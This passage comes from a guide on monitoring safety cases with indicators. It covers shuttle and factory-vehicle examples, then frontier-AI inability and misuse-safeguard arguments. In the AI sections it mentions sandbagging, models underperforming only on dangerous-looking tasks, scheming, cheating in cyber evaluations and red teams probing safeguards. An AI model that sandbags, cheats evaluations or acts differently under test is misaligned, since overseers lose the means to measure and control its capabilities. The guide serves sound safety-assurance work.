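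Kelly and McDermid list three ways to repair the argument: find more evidence, restrict its context, or weaken the requirement. Weakening the requirement needs the strongest justification, because changing the limit from one miss per 1,000 to two does not make the shuttle safer. The developer would have to show that the risk budget allows for the extra misses.

A repair can also undermine another part of the argument. For instance, if the repair slows a shuttle down, drivers may start overtaking it, although the safety case assumes that they stay behind it. Engineers therefore have to assess the effects of the repair just as they assessed the violation.

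Johansson and Koopman (2022), in *Continuous Learning Approach to Safety Engineering*, propose tracing from the safety case to engineering practices and then to safety outcomes. If shuttle 4 missed people because its camera was loose, a mechanic can tighten the camera, but the developer should also check whether the assembly instructions will cause the same fault in other shuttles.

### After a system update

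A software update, including one made in response to a violation, can break the links between the indicators and the safety case. Before release, the owner of each affected record should check that the claim still exists, the metric still measures the same thing and the reason for the threshold still holds.

Some tools regenerate parts of a safety case from templates after a change, which Cârlan and colleagues say removes the need for impact analysis. The indicator records still need checking, because if the regenerated claims have new identifiers, the old records no longer link to any claim.

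The new version also starts without any field data. The shuttle's record requires 10,000 encounters, which take about four weeks to collect. Until then, the dashboard should show "no reading" for the new version, not green.

When the software is updated, the operator should not carry over the old version's count, because a combined rate can hide a fault in the new version. If the new version misses two people in its first 1,000 encounters, that is too little data to prove a fault, but staff should review both misses immediately.

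The operator should close the old version's record but keep it. If the new software turns out to be worse and the operator reinstalls the old version, the old record applies again, including any violation that was still unresolved.

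## Auditing coverage and priority

Coverage is the extent to which the claims, assumptions and known defeaters of a safety case have indicators. To find claims without indicators, an auditor has to start from the safety case and look for the indicators, because even a complete record for every indicator doesn't show which claims have none. Coverage is easiest to see in a table.

### Building a coverage table

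The audit uses a table whose rows are the claims, assumptions and defeaters in the safety case and whose columns are the indicators. The auditor should fill in the rows first, because someone who begins with the indicators tends to remember the claims that fit them. For each cell, the auditor asks whether a violation of that indicator would count against that row in particular.

Suppose the operator of the business-park shuttle collects five metrics. Part of its table might look like this:

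| Part of the safety case | Close passes | Missed people | Approach speed | Distance at first detection | Low-confidence detections | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: the shuttle is acceptably unlikely to hit a pedestrian | Yes | | | | | None |
| Claim: it detects people within 12 metres | | Yes | | | | None |
| Claim: it stops within two seconds and 6 metres | Only after a failure | | | | | Lagging only |
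| Assumption: people move at no more than 2 metres per second | | | Yes | | | None |
| Assumption: the cameras have a clear view at 12 metres | | | | Logged, but no limit | | No threshold |
| Defeater: people wear or carry things that were absent from the staged crossings | | | | | Loosely related | Weak link |
| Defeater: the workshop fits an untested type of brake pad | | | | | | No indicator |
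| Assumption: the remaining risk is low enough to accept | | | | | | Nothing observable |

Each type of gap needs a different remedy. The brake pads have no indicator, but every month somebody could compare the parts in the maintenance records with those in the brake test report.

The stopping claim has only a lagging indicator, so the operator does not learn that the brakes are weak until a shuttle passes too close to somebody. The shuttle already logs its stopping distances, and a threshold of 5.5 metres would warn the operator while the 6-metre claim still holds. Close passes are also a lagging indicator for the top claim, but that matters less because the claims and assumptions beneath it can have earlier indicators.

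The count of low-confidence detections is a weak indicator of unfamiliar clothing because the software gives no confidence score to a person it misses completely, as it might miss someone under a large umbrella. The assumption of a clear view at 12 metres has a suitable metric in late first detections, but nobody has decided how many are too many, so no reading can count against the assumption.

Field measurements cannot settle whether a risk is low enough to accept, so the row for that claim needs a named person and a review date instead of an indicator. Auditors should be wary when a team labels a claim unobservable, because a team can apply that label to anything that is expensive to observe. For example, detection of people standing still seems unobservable until someone installs a fixed camera.

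It also helps to note the data source under each column. Approach speed, distance at first detection and low-confidence detections come from the shuttle's cameras, so one dirty lens could spoil all three indicators.

Software can do part of this check. Denney and Pai outline a formal rule that requires the argument to contain the reasoning behind every indicator, and every quantifiable part of the argument to have an indicator. The rule would catch a missing indicator for the 2-metre-per-second assumption. It would probably miss the brake pads, because that row contains no number. It also can't distinguish a strong link from a weak one.

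An indicator may also be defined but not yet in use. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2026) gives the support for each claim two scores, one for whether the company has specified a process and one for whether it has applied that process. An auditor can score indicators the same way and leave a cell empty until the indicator has produced data for the current software version.

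### Why a percentage misleads

Six of the eight rows in the shuttle's table have an entry under at least one indicator, so the operator could report 75% coverage. Only three rows have no gap, and counting only those gives 38%. If the operator leaves out the row with nothing observable, the 75% rises to 86%.

The percentage can also rise without any improvement in safety. If the operator adds 12 routine claims, such as "mechanics file their reports within a day", and attaches an indicator to each, 15 of 20 rows have no gap and the stricter figure doubles from 38% to 75%. The operator still can't tell that the brakes are weakening until a shuttle passes too close to someone.

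A better approach is to weight each row by what happens to the top claim if that row fails:

- **The top claim loses its support.** This applies to the detection and stopping claims and to the assumptions about walking pace, clear view and acceptable risk.
- **The top claim loses some evidence but may still be true.** This applies to the untested brake pads and the unfamiliar clothing.
- **The top claim is barely affected.** This applies to the routine claims about paperwork.

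The operator can then report that three of the five most important rows have gaps, and name them. The stopping claim and the clear-view assumption need work first, and the assumption about acceptable risk needs review.

A row's weight should reflect the consequence of a failure, not how likely the failure seems. RISSB's *Measuring Safety Performance* (2019), a guideline from the Australian rail industry's standards body, warns that indicators for only the highest-priority risks may give no insight into rare but severe incidents. A row may also seem very unlikely to fail only because nobody has checked it.

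More precise weights are possible but hard to justify. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, assigned confidence levels to the parts of a 105-element example safety case for a train control system. They also recorded who approved each piece of evidence, when, and with what equipment. A program then calculated how much confidence in the top claim would fall if one of these factors proved unreliable. One person had approved almost all the verification reports, and doubting that person's approvals cut confidence in the top claim by 67.68%.

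A single row of a coverage table would not show that dependence, so an auditor should also look for people, tools and data sources that many rows share. The second decimal place of the confidence levels means little. Hobbs and colleagues warn about spurious precision and treat the levels as starting points for comparison.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a similar experience with a safety case arguing that Google DeepMind's models lack the ability to scheme, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers don't intend. Two reviewers tried to calculate how strongly each piece of evidence supported the case. This made them examine the evidence more closely, but they didn't find the resulting numbers directly useful, because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Most coverage tables can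 therefore probably support no more detail than three broad bands.

### Arguing that the set is sufficient

A coverage table shows where the indicators are, but an assessor also needs the developer's reasons for believing that they are enough. Ratiu and colleagues set out those reasons as an argument with the same structure as a safety case. Its top claim is that the operator uses indicators to keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. Three claims support it:

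- **Definition.** The indicators cover the safety case well enough, and the operator keeps them up to date. This requires lagging indicators for every loss, incident and near miss at the level of the whole vehicle, leading indicators that predict losses early enough to react, and indicators on all the important parts of the argument.
- **Collection and analysis.** The operator collects violations dependably and analyses them in time, including the root cause of each.
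- **Response.** The operator updates the safety case and its indicators, restricts or maintains the vehicles as necessary, and changes the system itself.

Ratiu and colleagues then raise 11 challenges to their own argument. These five are the strongest:

- The system is so complex, and the world so open and changeable, that no set of indicators can detect every important failure of the safety case.
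- A large safety case has too many branches for indicators to cover all of them sufficiently.
- Too many claims may fail while their own indicators remain within their thresholds.
- Leading indicators may not give the team enough time to respond before a loss.
- The response may be too late or may not work.

The 506 elements in the Large Hadron Collider's safety case don't all need indicators, provided that the developer covers those whose failure would invalidate the top claim and gives a reason for each important omission. The challenge of an open world is harder because indicators for known problems don't cover unknown ones. The developer can only look for surprises and limit the harm they could do, for example by keeping the shuttle slow.

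Ratiu and colleagues do not challenge the claim that the mechanism for collecting violations is dependable, because they consider it less uncertain. This seems too generous. If a shuttle's data link breaks, the operator receives no violations from that shuttle, just as if it were performing well. The operator should therefore count the readings that arrive as well as the violations, and treat a missing reading as a fault.

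### Indicators about the indicators

To check whether the challenges come true, Ratiu and colleagues propose eight meta-indicators, which measure whether the other indicators are working.

| What the meta-indicator detects | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A loss occurs without a violation lower in the argument | The indicators gave no early warning |
| A high-level indicator is in violation but no low-level one is | The low-level indicators predict too little |
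| A low-level indicator has another violation before the team finishes analysing the last one | The team can't keep up |
| The team finds no conclusive cause for a violation | The system needs better diagnostics |
| Low-level violations continue, and the data don't explain them | The system has changed unnoticed, or the indicators are weak |
| The same violation recurs after a response | The response didn't work |
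| High-level violations remain a surprise after the team revises the low-level indicators | The revision didn't improve prediction |
| Violations continue after the operator restricts operation | The restriction is too loose, and the fleet may have to stop |

The two indicators at the top of the table matter most for coverage. Suppose a shuttle hits someone who steps out from behind a parked van. During the previous month, the shuttles failed to detect 0.5 people per 1,000, and nobody approached the road faster than walking pace. No lower-level indicator was in violation, so the meta-indicator shows that the set of indicators gave no warning of the loss.

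The coverage table then helps to find the reason. The log shows that 40 people that month were less than 10 metres away when shuttles first detected them, but the assumption about a clear view had no threshold, so the operator had no rule for recognising this as a warning.

This meta-indicator needs a tighter definition. As Ratiu and colleagues word it, any violation lower in the argument stops it from triggering, even one unrelated to the loss. Suppose a safety case has 20 independent low-level indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month. The chance that at least one is in violation in a given month is 64%, so the meta-indicator would miss almost two-thirds of unforeseen losses. The operator should count only violations that occurred before the loss and could have had the same cause.

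The meta-indicator for high-level violations will usually have more data than the one for losses, because losses are rare. Suppose the monthly number of close passes crosses its threshold eight times in two years. If a low-level indicator was in violation during the month before five of these crossings, and no low-level indicator was in violation during the month before the other three, then three of the eight had no warning.

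Five warnings out of eight are stronger evidence that the low-level indicators predict close passes if those indicators are rarely in violation. If they are in violation in half of all months, chance alone would produce five or more warnings 36% of the time. If they are in violation in only one month in ten, chance would do so less than once in 1,000 times, so the indicators probably do predict close passes.

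The auditor should also read the three cases that came without warning. If in each one the shuttle detected the person on time but braked late on wet leaves, there was no warning because the stopping claim has only lagging indicators. The remedy, as Ratiu and colleagues recommend, is to add a lower-level indicator.

That remedy doesn't suit a safety case with a faulty inference from the lower claims to the top claim, like the van example before the developer added the assumption about a clear view. The developer has to repair such an argument before knowing what to measure.

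Ratiu and colleagues propose the meta-indicators without a field test. They call the set incomplete and leave its validation to future work. Later papers on related subjects don't supply that test:

- Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, derive indicators from defeaters and demonstrate the method on a driving function for construction zones. Their subject is how to choose indicators.
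- Herd and Heinemann describe the meta-indicators but don't try them out, and their own indicator ran only in a simulator.
- *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes monitoring of real customers' cars that use BMW's Personal Pilot L3, and reports that all parameters are within expected norms. A set of satisfied indicators doesn't show whether they would have given a warning if something had gone wrong.

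A company with several years of records could test its low-level indicators without waiting for new incidents. It could hide every past loss and high-level violation from analysts and ask them to identify the months when those indicators gave a relevant warning.

### Ranking by importance

An operator that can't monitor everything has to decide which parts to monitor first. Jaradat and Punnekkat rank the components of their factory vehicle in two ways, then let engineers adjust the order. The unwanted event is the loss of obstacle detection while the vehicle is moving.

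| Fault | Importance | Slack | Engineers' priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system fails | 13.6 million | 7.54 | 1 |
| Wiring between battery and control system fails | 13.6 million | 0.60 | None |
| Vehicle is stuck on the wrong battery | 13.6 million | 1.01 | 3 |
| One of the two laser sensors fails | 26 | 8,137.5 | 2 |

The importance score, called risk achievement worth, is how many times more likely the unwanted event becomes if the fault has already happened. If the control system fails, the vehicle stops detecting obstacles, so the probability of that event rises from 7.36 × 10⁻⁸ to 1, a factor of about 13.6 million. If one laser sensor fails, the other still works, so the probability rises only to about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, a factor of 26.

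This score separates single-point failures from those that have a backup, but it can't rank the single-point failures against one another. All three make the unwanted event certain, so they score almost the same, however likely each one is.

Slack is the percentage by which a fault's rate can exceed its predicted rate before the vehicle exceeds its limit, if everything else stays as predicted. The wiring has 60% slack. The three single faults share one margin, so ranking them from least to most slack is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest predicted failure rate.

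An overoptimistic prediction makes the slack look larger than it is. If a supplier states a tenth of the true failure rate for the control system, the system's slack appears more than ten times as large as it is, and the system moves down the priority list when it should move up.

The wiring seems to deserve monitoring most on both measures. It has the least slack, shares the highest importance score and accounts for about 60% of the predicted risk. Yet it has no priority in the table, where the control system comes first. Jaradat and Punnekkat say they assume this choice to give a clear example, and they don't argue for it, although their method does let engineers drop a highly ranked component whose failure rate is stable.

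Comparing the slack with the possible error in the prediction could justify the choice. Suppose the wiring estimate comes from decades of experience and is accurate to within 30%. The true rate would then stay within the 60% slack. Suppose also that the control system's rate comes only from the supplier's calculation and could be 100 times too low. That error would far exceed its slack, so the control system should come first.

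By the same reasoning, the wiring would also need an indicator if vibration on the factory floor could triple the rate at which wires break, because that would exceed its slack. RISSB recommends a similar comparison for railways, in which operators rate each control by how much its failure would increase the likelihood of an incident and how susceptible it is to deterioration, shortcuts or uncertainty. Controls that rate highly on both get indicators first.

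The laser sensors are a reasonable second choice despite their low importance score of 26, because that score is correct only if they fail independently. If mud can cover both sensors at once, the vehicle has another single-point failure, with a score of 13.6 million. Jaradat and Punnekkat assume that the fault tree includes all such shared causes, but it contains no event that disables both sensors together, so a ranking based on the tree can't include that failure.

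A high rank also doesn't make a component easy to monitor. The control system fails too rarely to monitor by counting failures, so the operator would need to count a more frequent event, such as restarts or corrected memory errors. Whatever the operator chooses, it should record the importance, the slack, the possible error in the prediction and the reason for the decision, so that an auditor can disagree with a particular step.

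### The auditor's questions

An auditor rarely has time to check every row of a large coverage table. It makes sense to check all the rows that could invalidate the top claim and a random sample of the rest. If one in ten of the remaining rows has an unnoticed gap, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

These questions should expose most weaknesses:

1. Which assumptions would bring down the top claim if they were false, and what would show that each had failed?
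2. Which important rows have no indicator, and who accepted the reason?
3. Does every indicator have a threshold, an owner and recent data for the version now in use?
4. Which indicators have never had a violation, and has anyone checked that they can detect one?
5. Which indicators depend on the same sensor, reviewer or database?
6. Which losses and high-level violations came without a relevant warning, and what changed afterwards?
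7. Which defeaters did the team dismiss, and what would make it reconsider?
8. When did the team last remove an indicator, and why?

Dismissed defeaters matter to the audit because the coverage table may omit them. Gohar and colleagues want the record to preserve the reasons for a dismissal, the arguments on each side and any conditions for revisiting it. A defeater dismissed without a recorded reason may be a coverage gap that someone has removed from the table.

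The question about removing indicators addresses what RISSB calls indicator fatigue, when people put their effort into collecting data instead of making improvements.

The auditor can also ask an engineer who hasn't seen the indicators to list the five most likely ways for the top claim to fail. If two of the five are missing from the table, the team needs to search for defeaters again, even if the existing rows have no gaps.

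### Signs that the data came first

A team can choose indicators from whatever data it already has and write the links to claims afterwards, and RISSB lists choosing metrics this way among its pitfalls. Each of these signs has an innocent explanation, but several together are a reason to doubt the set:

- Nearly every indicator comes from the vehicle's standard log, and the team never had to install a sensor or start a new record.
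- The rows about equipment are full, while those about people, weather and maintenance are empty.
- The claims repeat the metrics. For example, "brake temperature stays below 300 degrees" appears in the safety case, but nothing above it in the argument depends on brake temperature.
- The metrics use a convenient denominator, such as kilometres, when the claims concern people.
- The thresholds are just above the fleet's recent averages, and nobody can explain them in terms of a claim.
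- The indicators are older than the safety case, or the company uses the same list for a different product.

A list of indicators from a respected source may still not suit a particular site. Whewell (2012) argues in *Performance Indicators* that indicators for major accidents must be based on each company's own processes, risks and controls. An auditor can test a borrowed list by picking an indicator and asking which accident at the site it would help prevent.

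It also helps to ask the team what it wanted to monitor but couldn't. A team that worked from the safety case will usually have several examples, because some important claims are hard to measure, while one that worked from its existing data may have none.

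## Deriving indicators from the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability

Some claims are hard to monitor because they concern something a system can't do. An inability argument holds that an AI model is safe because it can't cause a particular harm, even if nothing stops it from trying. In 2024, developers of advanced language models mostly relied on this argument, often without writing it down. The evidence for it comes from tests before release, and users may later elicit capabilities that the testers did not.

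### A template for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, gave the first detailed statement of the argument. They wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and at what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The template argues in four steps that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks:

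1. The developer lists risk models, each of which combines a type of attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. The worked example is a technical non-expert who uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
2. For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous activity. The example uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to recover a hidden string from a test system, so a computer can grade the result.
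3. The developer chooses the evaluation settings. The model may work alone, work with hints from an evaluator, or assist human volunteers.
4. The developer runs the tests and compares the results with a capability threshold. In the example, the model must not raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next type of attacker up.

The developer needs to test only the easiest risk models, because an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This saves work, but if the developer's list of risk models omits an easy route to harm, nobody tests it.

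To set the capability threshold, someone has to measure how well non-experts and apprentices do on the proxy tasks without the model. Goemans and colleagues concede that volunteers in an experiment may not have the motives or constraints of real attackers. The developer also has to show that the tests drew out as much of the model's ability as the attacker could. Drawing out that ability, which evaluators call elicitation, involves better prompts, tools such as a web browser, and fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the task).

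The template treats new kinds of attack separately because nobody can write a test for an attack they haven't imagined. For these, the safety case relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. For familiar kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public leaderboards and developer forums for new ways to improve models, but they don't specify a metric or threshold for the findings.

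Later work has mostly developed parts of this structure. In 2025, AISI published papers on using safety cases to carry out developers' safety plans, an example safety case for safeguards, and a protocol for elicitation experiments. It also tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Google DeepMind applied the inability argument to scheming in the safety case whose reviewers found their own probabilities too subjective to be useful.

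### Five assumptions and their indicators

The argument relies on at least five assumptions that can fail after release or turn out never to have been true. The indicators in the table are newly derived from the template rather than taken from published practice, and the numbers are invented. Suppose the model solves 36% of the proxy tasks in the developer's tests, and the capability threshold is 60%, the score of a cybersecurity apprentice.

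| Assumption | Metric | Threshold | Data source | Field or repeated testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk models include every easy route to serious harm | Confirmed cases of harm, or attempts at it, that fit no risk model | One case | Abuse reports, incident reports, warnings from security agencies | Field |
| The proxy tasks are no harder for the model than the real activity | Realistic exercises that the model completes after failing the matching proxy tasks | One exercise, confirmed by a second run | Simulated networks, authorised security tests by customers | Mostly testing |
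| The evaluators drew out what users can | Best outside score on the developer's proxy tasks | 48% | Outside evaluators with a private copy of the tasks | Testing |
| The same assumption | Most computing that any user spends on one task | Half the computing allowed in the tests | Usage logs | Field |
| Later tools and fine-tuning add little | Points gained on the proxy tasks since the last test | More than three in a month | Monthly reruns with the best new tools | Testing |
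| The model behaves in use as it does in tests | Gap in success rates between matched harmless tasks in tests and in use | 10 points, with at least 200 tasks in each setting | Customers' sessions, with permission, and reruns of the same tasks | Both |

A proxy task that is harder than the real activity can hide a dangerous capability, because a model may fail the task and still succeed at the real activity. An easier task causes only false alarms, since a model that fails it would fail the real activity too. For example, an exercise may be too hard because it requires the model to find one particular flaw, while a real attacker can try many targets and needs only one to be weak. Repeating the same exercises can't reveal that they are too hard, so the indicator has to come from a more realistic test.

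Measuring how much computing users devote to a task in the field can give warning before anyone is harmed. AISI limits how much text its agents can process in a test, and it reported in 2026 that raising the limit changes measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve. A user whose agent processes more text on one task than the testers allowed is therefore outside the tested conditions. The log will not identify all of these users, because an attacker can divide the work among several accounts.

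How much later training adds to a model's dangerous capabilities depends partly on who controls the model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can decide who may fine-tune it. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with enough computing power can continue the training. AISI found in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that the effect may not survive fine-tuning.

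A model that kept learning from its users would make the problem much worse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that test results for such a model would gradually become outdated, with no new version to prompt another test. One proposed remedy is to limit how far the model may drift from its tested state and re-evaluate it automatically if it exceeds that limit. As of January 2026, the most advanced models did not yet learn this way at scale.

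The last indicator in the table would miss a model that underperforms only when a task looks dangerous, because such a model will do equally well on harmless tasks in both settings. Goemans and colleagues rely mainly on fine-tuning to expose deliberate underperformance, but acknowledge that this can fail, for instance when the training examples are poor.

### Setting the alarm for outside scores

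The best outside score is the most useful of these indicators because it uses the same scale as the claim. The argument margin is 24 points. Suppose that earlier models gained at most three points a month after release as users found better tools, and that the developer needs four months to build and test safeguards. The score could rise by 12 points in that time, so the alarm should be set at 48%.

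Taking the best of many scores makes a false alarm more likely. If the suite has 100 tasks and the model has an independent 36% chance of solving each, a single team has about a 1% chance of reaching 48 by luck. If 20 teams try, the chance that at least one does is 17%. The developer should rerun the winning team's method several times, preferably on new tasks, before concluding that the margin has shrunk.

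Someone should also read the records of the winning run, because a score that a model gets by cheating is weak evidence of whether it can do the task. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating behaviour in all its cyber capability evaluations.

A low outside score is weaker evidence than a high one. Goemans and colleagues point out that some people have reasons not to disclose their improvements, and that a government may have better training data than the evaluators. The best published score is therefore a lower bound on what someone can achieve. They suggest setting the capability threshold conservatively to allow for this. However, a lower threshold also rules out inability arguments for some harmless models.

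### Simulated networks from April to December 2026

AISI measures cyber capability partly with ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. Its 2026 results show how quickly a claim of inability can go out of date.

| Published | Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones, small and weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 3 of 10 runs |
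| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy, with stronger defences | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | All 11 completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | All 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones as a 32-step exercise that would take a person about 20 hours. No model had completed it before. In April, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The May results come from an AISI post quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The improvement from three to six takeovers in ten runs could easily be chance, but no model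 had previously completed Cooling Tower.

Zero Energy was a much harder test. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the test has no deliberately planted route for the model to find. AISI spent five months building it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute's chief executive had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs succeeded within 15.4 hours, and the median cost was $168.

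The results don't show that these models could take over a typical company. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no person or AI system responded to the intrusion, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A mistake in the setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI thinks better tools, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results.

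The table shows the weakness of a metric that counts only complete takeovers. On Zero Energy, the count went from none for GPT-5.6 Sol to every completed run for GPT-6 Astra, with no intermediate reading that could have set off an alarm. These are different models, so the table doesn't show one released model gaining ability.

Counting partial progress gives earlier warning than counting only completed attempts. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the exercise but averaged 16 of the 32 steps, and Mythos Preview averaged 22. A developer claiming that its model cannot complete a takeover could therefore set an alarm at, say, 12 steps.

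Tasks of graded difficulty have the same advantage. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the model evaluation company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top tier. The easy challenges are nearly too easy to be a useful test, but the top tier can still show improvement. The 49-point gain on easy challenges is also twice the margin in the invented example, so a new model needs its own safety case, whatever margin its predecessor had.

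The assumed rise of three points a month needs the same scrutiny. AISI reported in 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every few months, that this doubling had sped up, and that recent models had exceeded AISI's earlier trends. A developer who sets an alarm from past rates should therefore allow for acceleration and recalculate the alarm after each major release by any company.

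### The novice trial in biology

A score on a proxy task doesn't show how much a model helps a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured this directly in 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models, without safety classifiers.

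Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). This is better evidence than a benchmark for a claim that these models give novices no substantial help, because it measures what people did in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues conclude that strong benchmark results may overstate how much models help with physical work. If so, the proxy tasks in biology erred in the safe direction for these models and users.

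The evidence is still weak because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rate they saw, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds of success about two times in three. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This result would neither confirm nor refute a safety case's claim that the model no more than doubles a novice's chance of success.

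Partial progress was again more informative than completion. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with language models did better on 21 of them. A developer who repeats such a trial as an indicator should therefore base the threshold on the steps people reach and set it before seeing the results.

The trial also shows that this kind of evidence arrives slowly. Two new models came out while it was running, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after it ended. They warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, since newer models make fewer errors and people will get better at using them. Many participants made limited use of the models they had, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. A trial like this can serve as a yearly check on the proxy tasks, but it's too slow to provide early warning.

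### If misuse shows only after the claim has failed

By the time an investigator confirms that a model helped a non-expert carry out an attack, the claim that the model lacks this capability has been false for some time. Goemans and colleagues accept a version of this objection for new kinds of attack, noting that harm could occur faster than monitoring can detect it.

The delay can be long. Suppose misuse succeeds once a month after the claim fails, and investigators trace one case in ten back to the model. The developer will wait ten months on average for the first confirmed case. The proxy score could have crossed 48% well before any of these attacks, so the indicators that protect people measure the margin. Most of them come from repeated testing.

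This is a good argument against relying on counts of misuse, but other field data can provide evidence before anyone uses the model to cause harm. Usage logs can show that someone is using far more compute than the testers did. Customers who test their own security may report that the model succeeded at something it failed in the developer's evaluation.

Margin indicators also can't replace reports of misuse, because the margin depends on the proxy tasks. If those tasks are harder than the real activity, or the list of risk models has a gap, the best outside score can stay at 40% while criminals use the model successfully. A single confirmed case would then show that the claim is false and that the margin was not a valid measure of the dangerous capability.

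More seriously, the margin can disappear in a single step. Suppose a new tool once added 15 points to an earlier model's score overnight. A similar tool would take a model at 47%, just under the alarm, to 62%, past the capability threshold. An alarm at 44% would leave room for one such jump, but the score could then be 59% with no time to build anything. The developer therefore also needs a restriction it can apply the same day, such as limiting the riskiest uses to customers whose identity it has checked.

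An expiry date adds protection because it takes effect even if no indicator is triggered. *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches a safety case with a buffer for a year of expected improvement in prompts and tools, and for extra training with about 10% of the original compute. Once these buffers run out, the developer must prepare a new safety case. The training limit is easy to check if the developer controls access to the model. The year of improvement is only a forecast, and a developer who had based it on AISI's earlier trend for cyber tasks would probably have underestimated the improvement.

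### When the claim expires

Evidence may stop supporting an inability claim before anyone shows that the model has the capability. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's Critical level of cyber capability. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level. In September, OODA Loop reported that OpenAI now believed Astra met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards during development and before release.

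One defeater had undercut the inability argument by August, and another had rebutted its conclusion by September. OpenAI reached both stages before release, when changing the argument was easiest. For a model already in use, the developer should act at the first stage, because once it "cannot rule out" the dangerous capability, the inability argument no longer shows that the model lacks it.

The developer then has four options:

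- Gather better evidence. A model that passes the proxy tasks may still be little help to people, and a large enough trial with current models could support a new claim to that effect.
- Narrow the context, for example by restricting access to approved organisations or limiting the computing that a user can spend on one task. The tests then have to match the narrower use.
- Replace the inability argument with one that safeguards prevent misuse, which needs its own evidence and indicators.
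- Withdraw the model. Goemans and colleagues list the strong commercial incentives against this as a defeater in their template, so the safety case should name the person who can order it.

Raising the capability threshold from 60% to 70% is justified only if the original baseline was wrong, for example if a new trial shows that apprentices score 70% without help.

A developer that has published a model's weights has fewer options because it can't recall the copies or make their owners keep the safeguards. Goemans and colleagues say the safety case for such a model may need more foresight. The case has to allow for all the improvements made while people are still using the copies. A later violation is useful for little more than warning defenders.

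This also limits what withdrawing other models can achieve. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months in cyber performance, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, later published the weights of Kimi K3. According to TechInformed, British and American government testers had found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

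If the developer changes to a safeguards argument, the indicators that track the margin no longer support the top claim, and the developer should close those indicators' records, noting the date and the reason. The risk models remain useful because they describe the attackers the safeguards must now stop.

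## Deriving indicators from claims about misuse safeguards

A developer that can't argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability can argue instead that safeguards keep people from using that capability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets out such an argument for a hypothetical company that offers an AI assistant online. The company's tests have shown that the assistant would help people cause large-scale harm without safeguards, so the safety case has to show that the safeguards reduce that risk enough.

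### The claims and the safeguards

The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a stated threshold. The unit could be deaths or financial damage per year. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one known pathway. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.
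- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk from that pathway stays below the threshold.
- The developer will keep the safeguards in place or improve them.

Most of the argument supports the second claim, that the developer's evaluations put an upper limit on the risk one month ahead and that the developer will correct any dangerous trend within one month of identifying it. The evaluations support this limit only if several further claims hold. The test requests must resemble what misusers ask for, and the safeguards under test must be no stronger than those in use. The red team, the people the developer pays to try to get past the safeguards, must be more competent on average than novices. The model must also behave in tests as it does in use.

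The example assumes six safeguards:

- training the assistant to refuse harmful requests;
- identity checks on new users;
- classifiers, separate models that check each request and each answer and block harmful ones;
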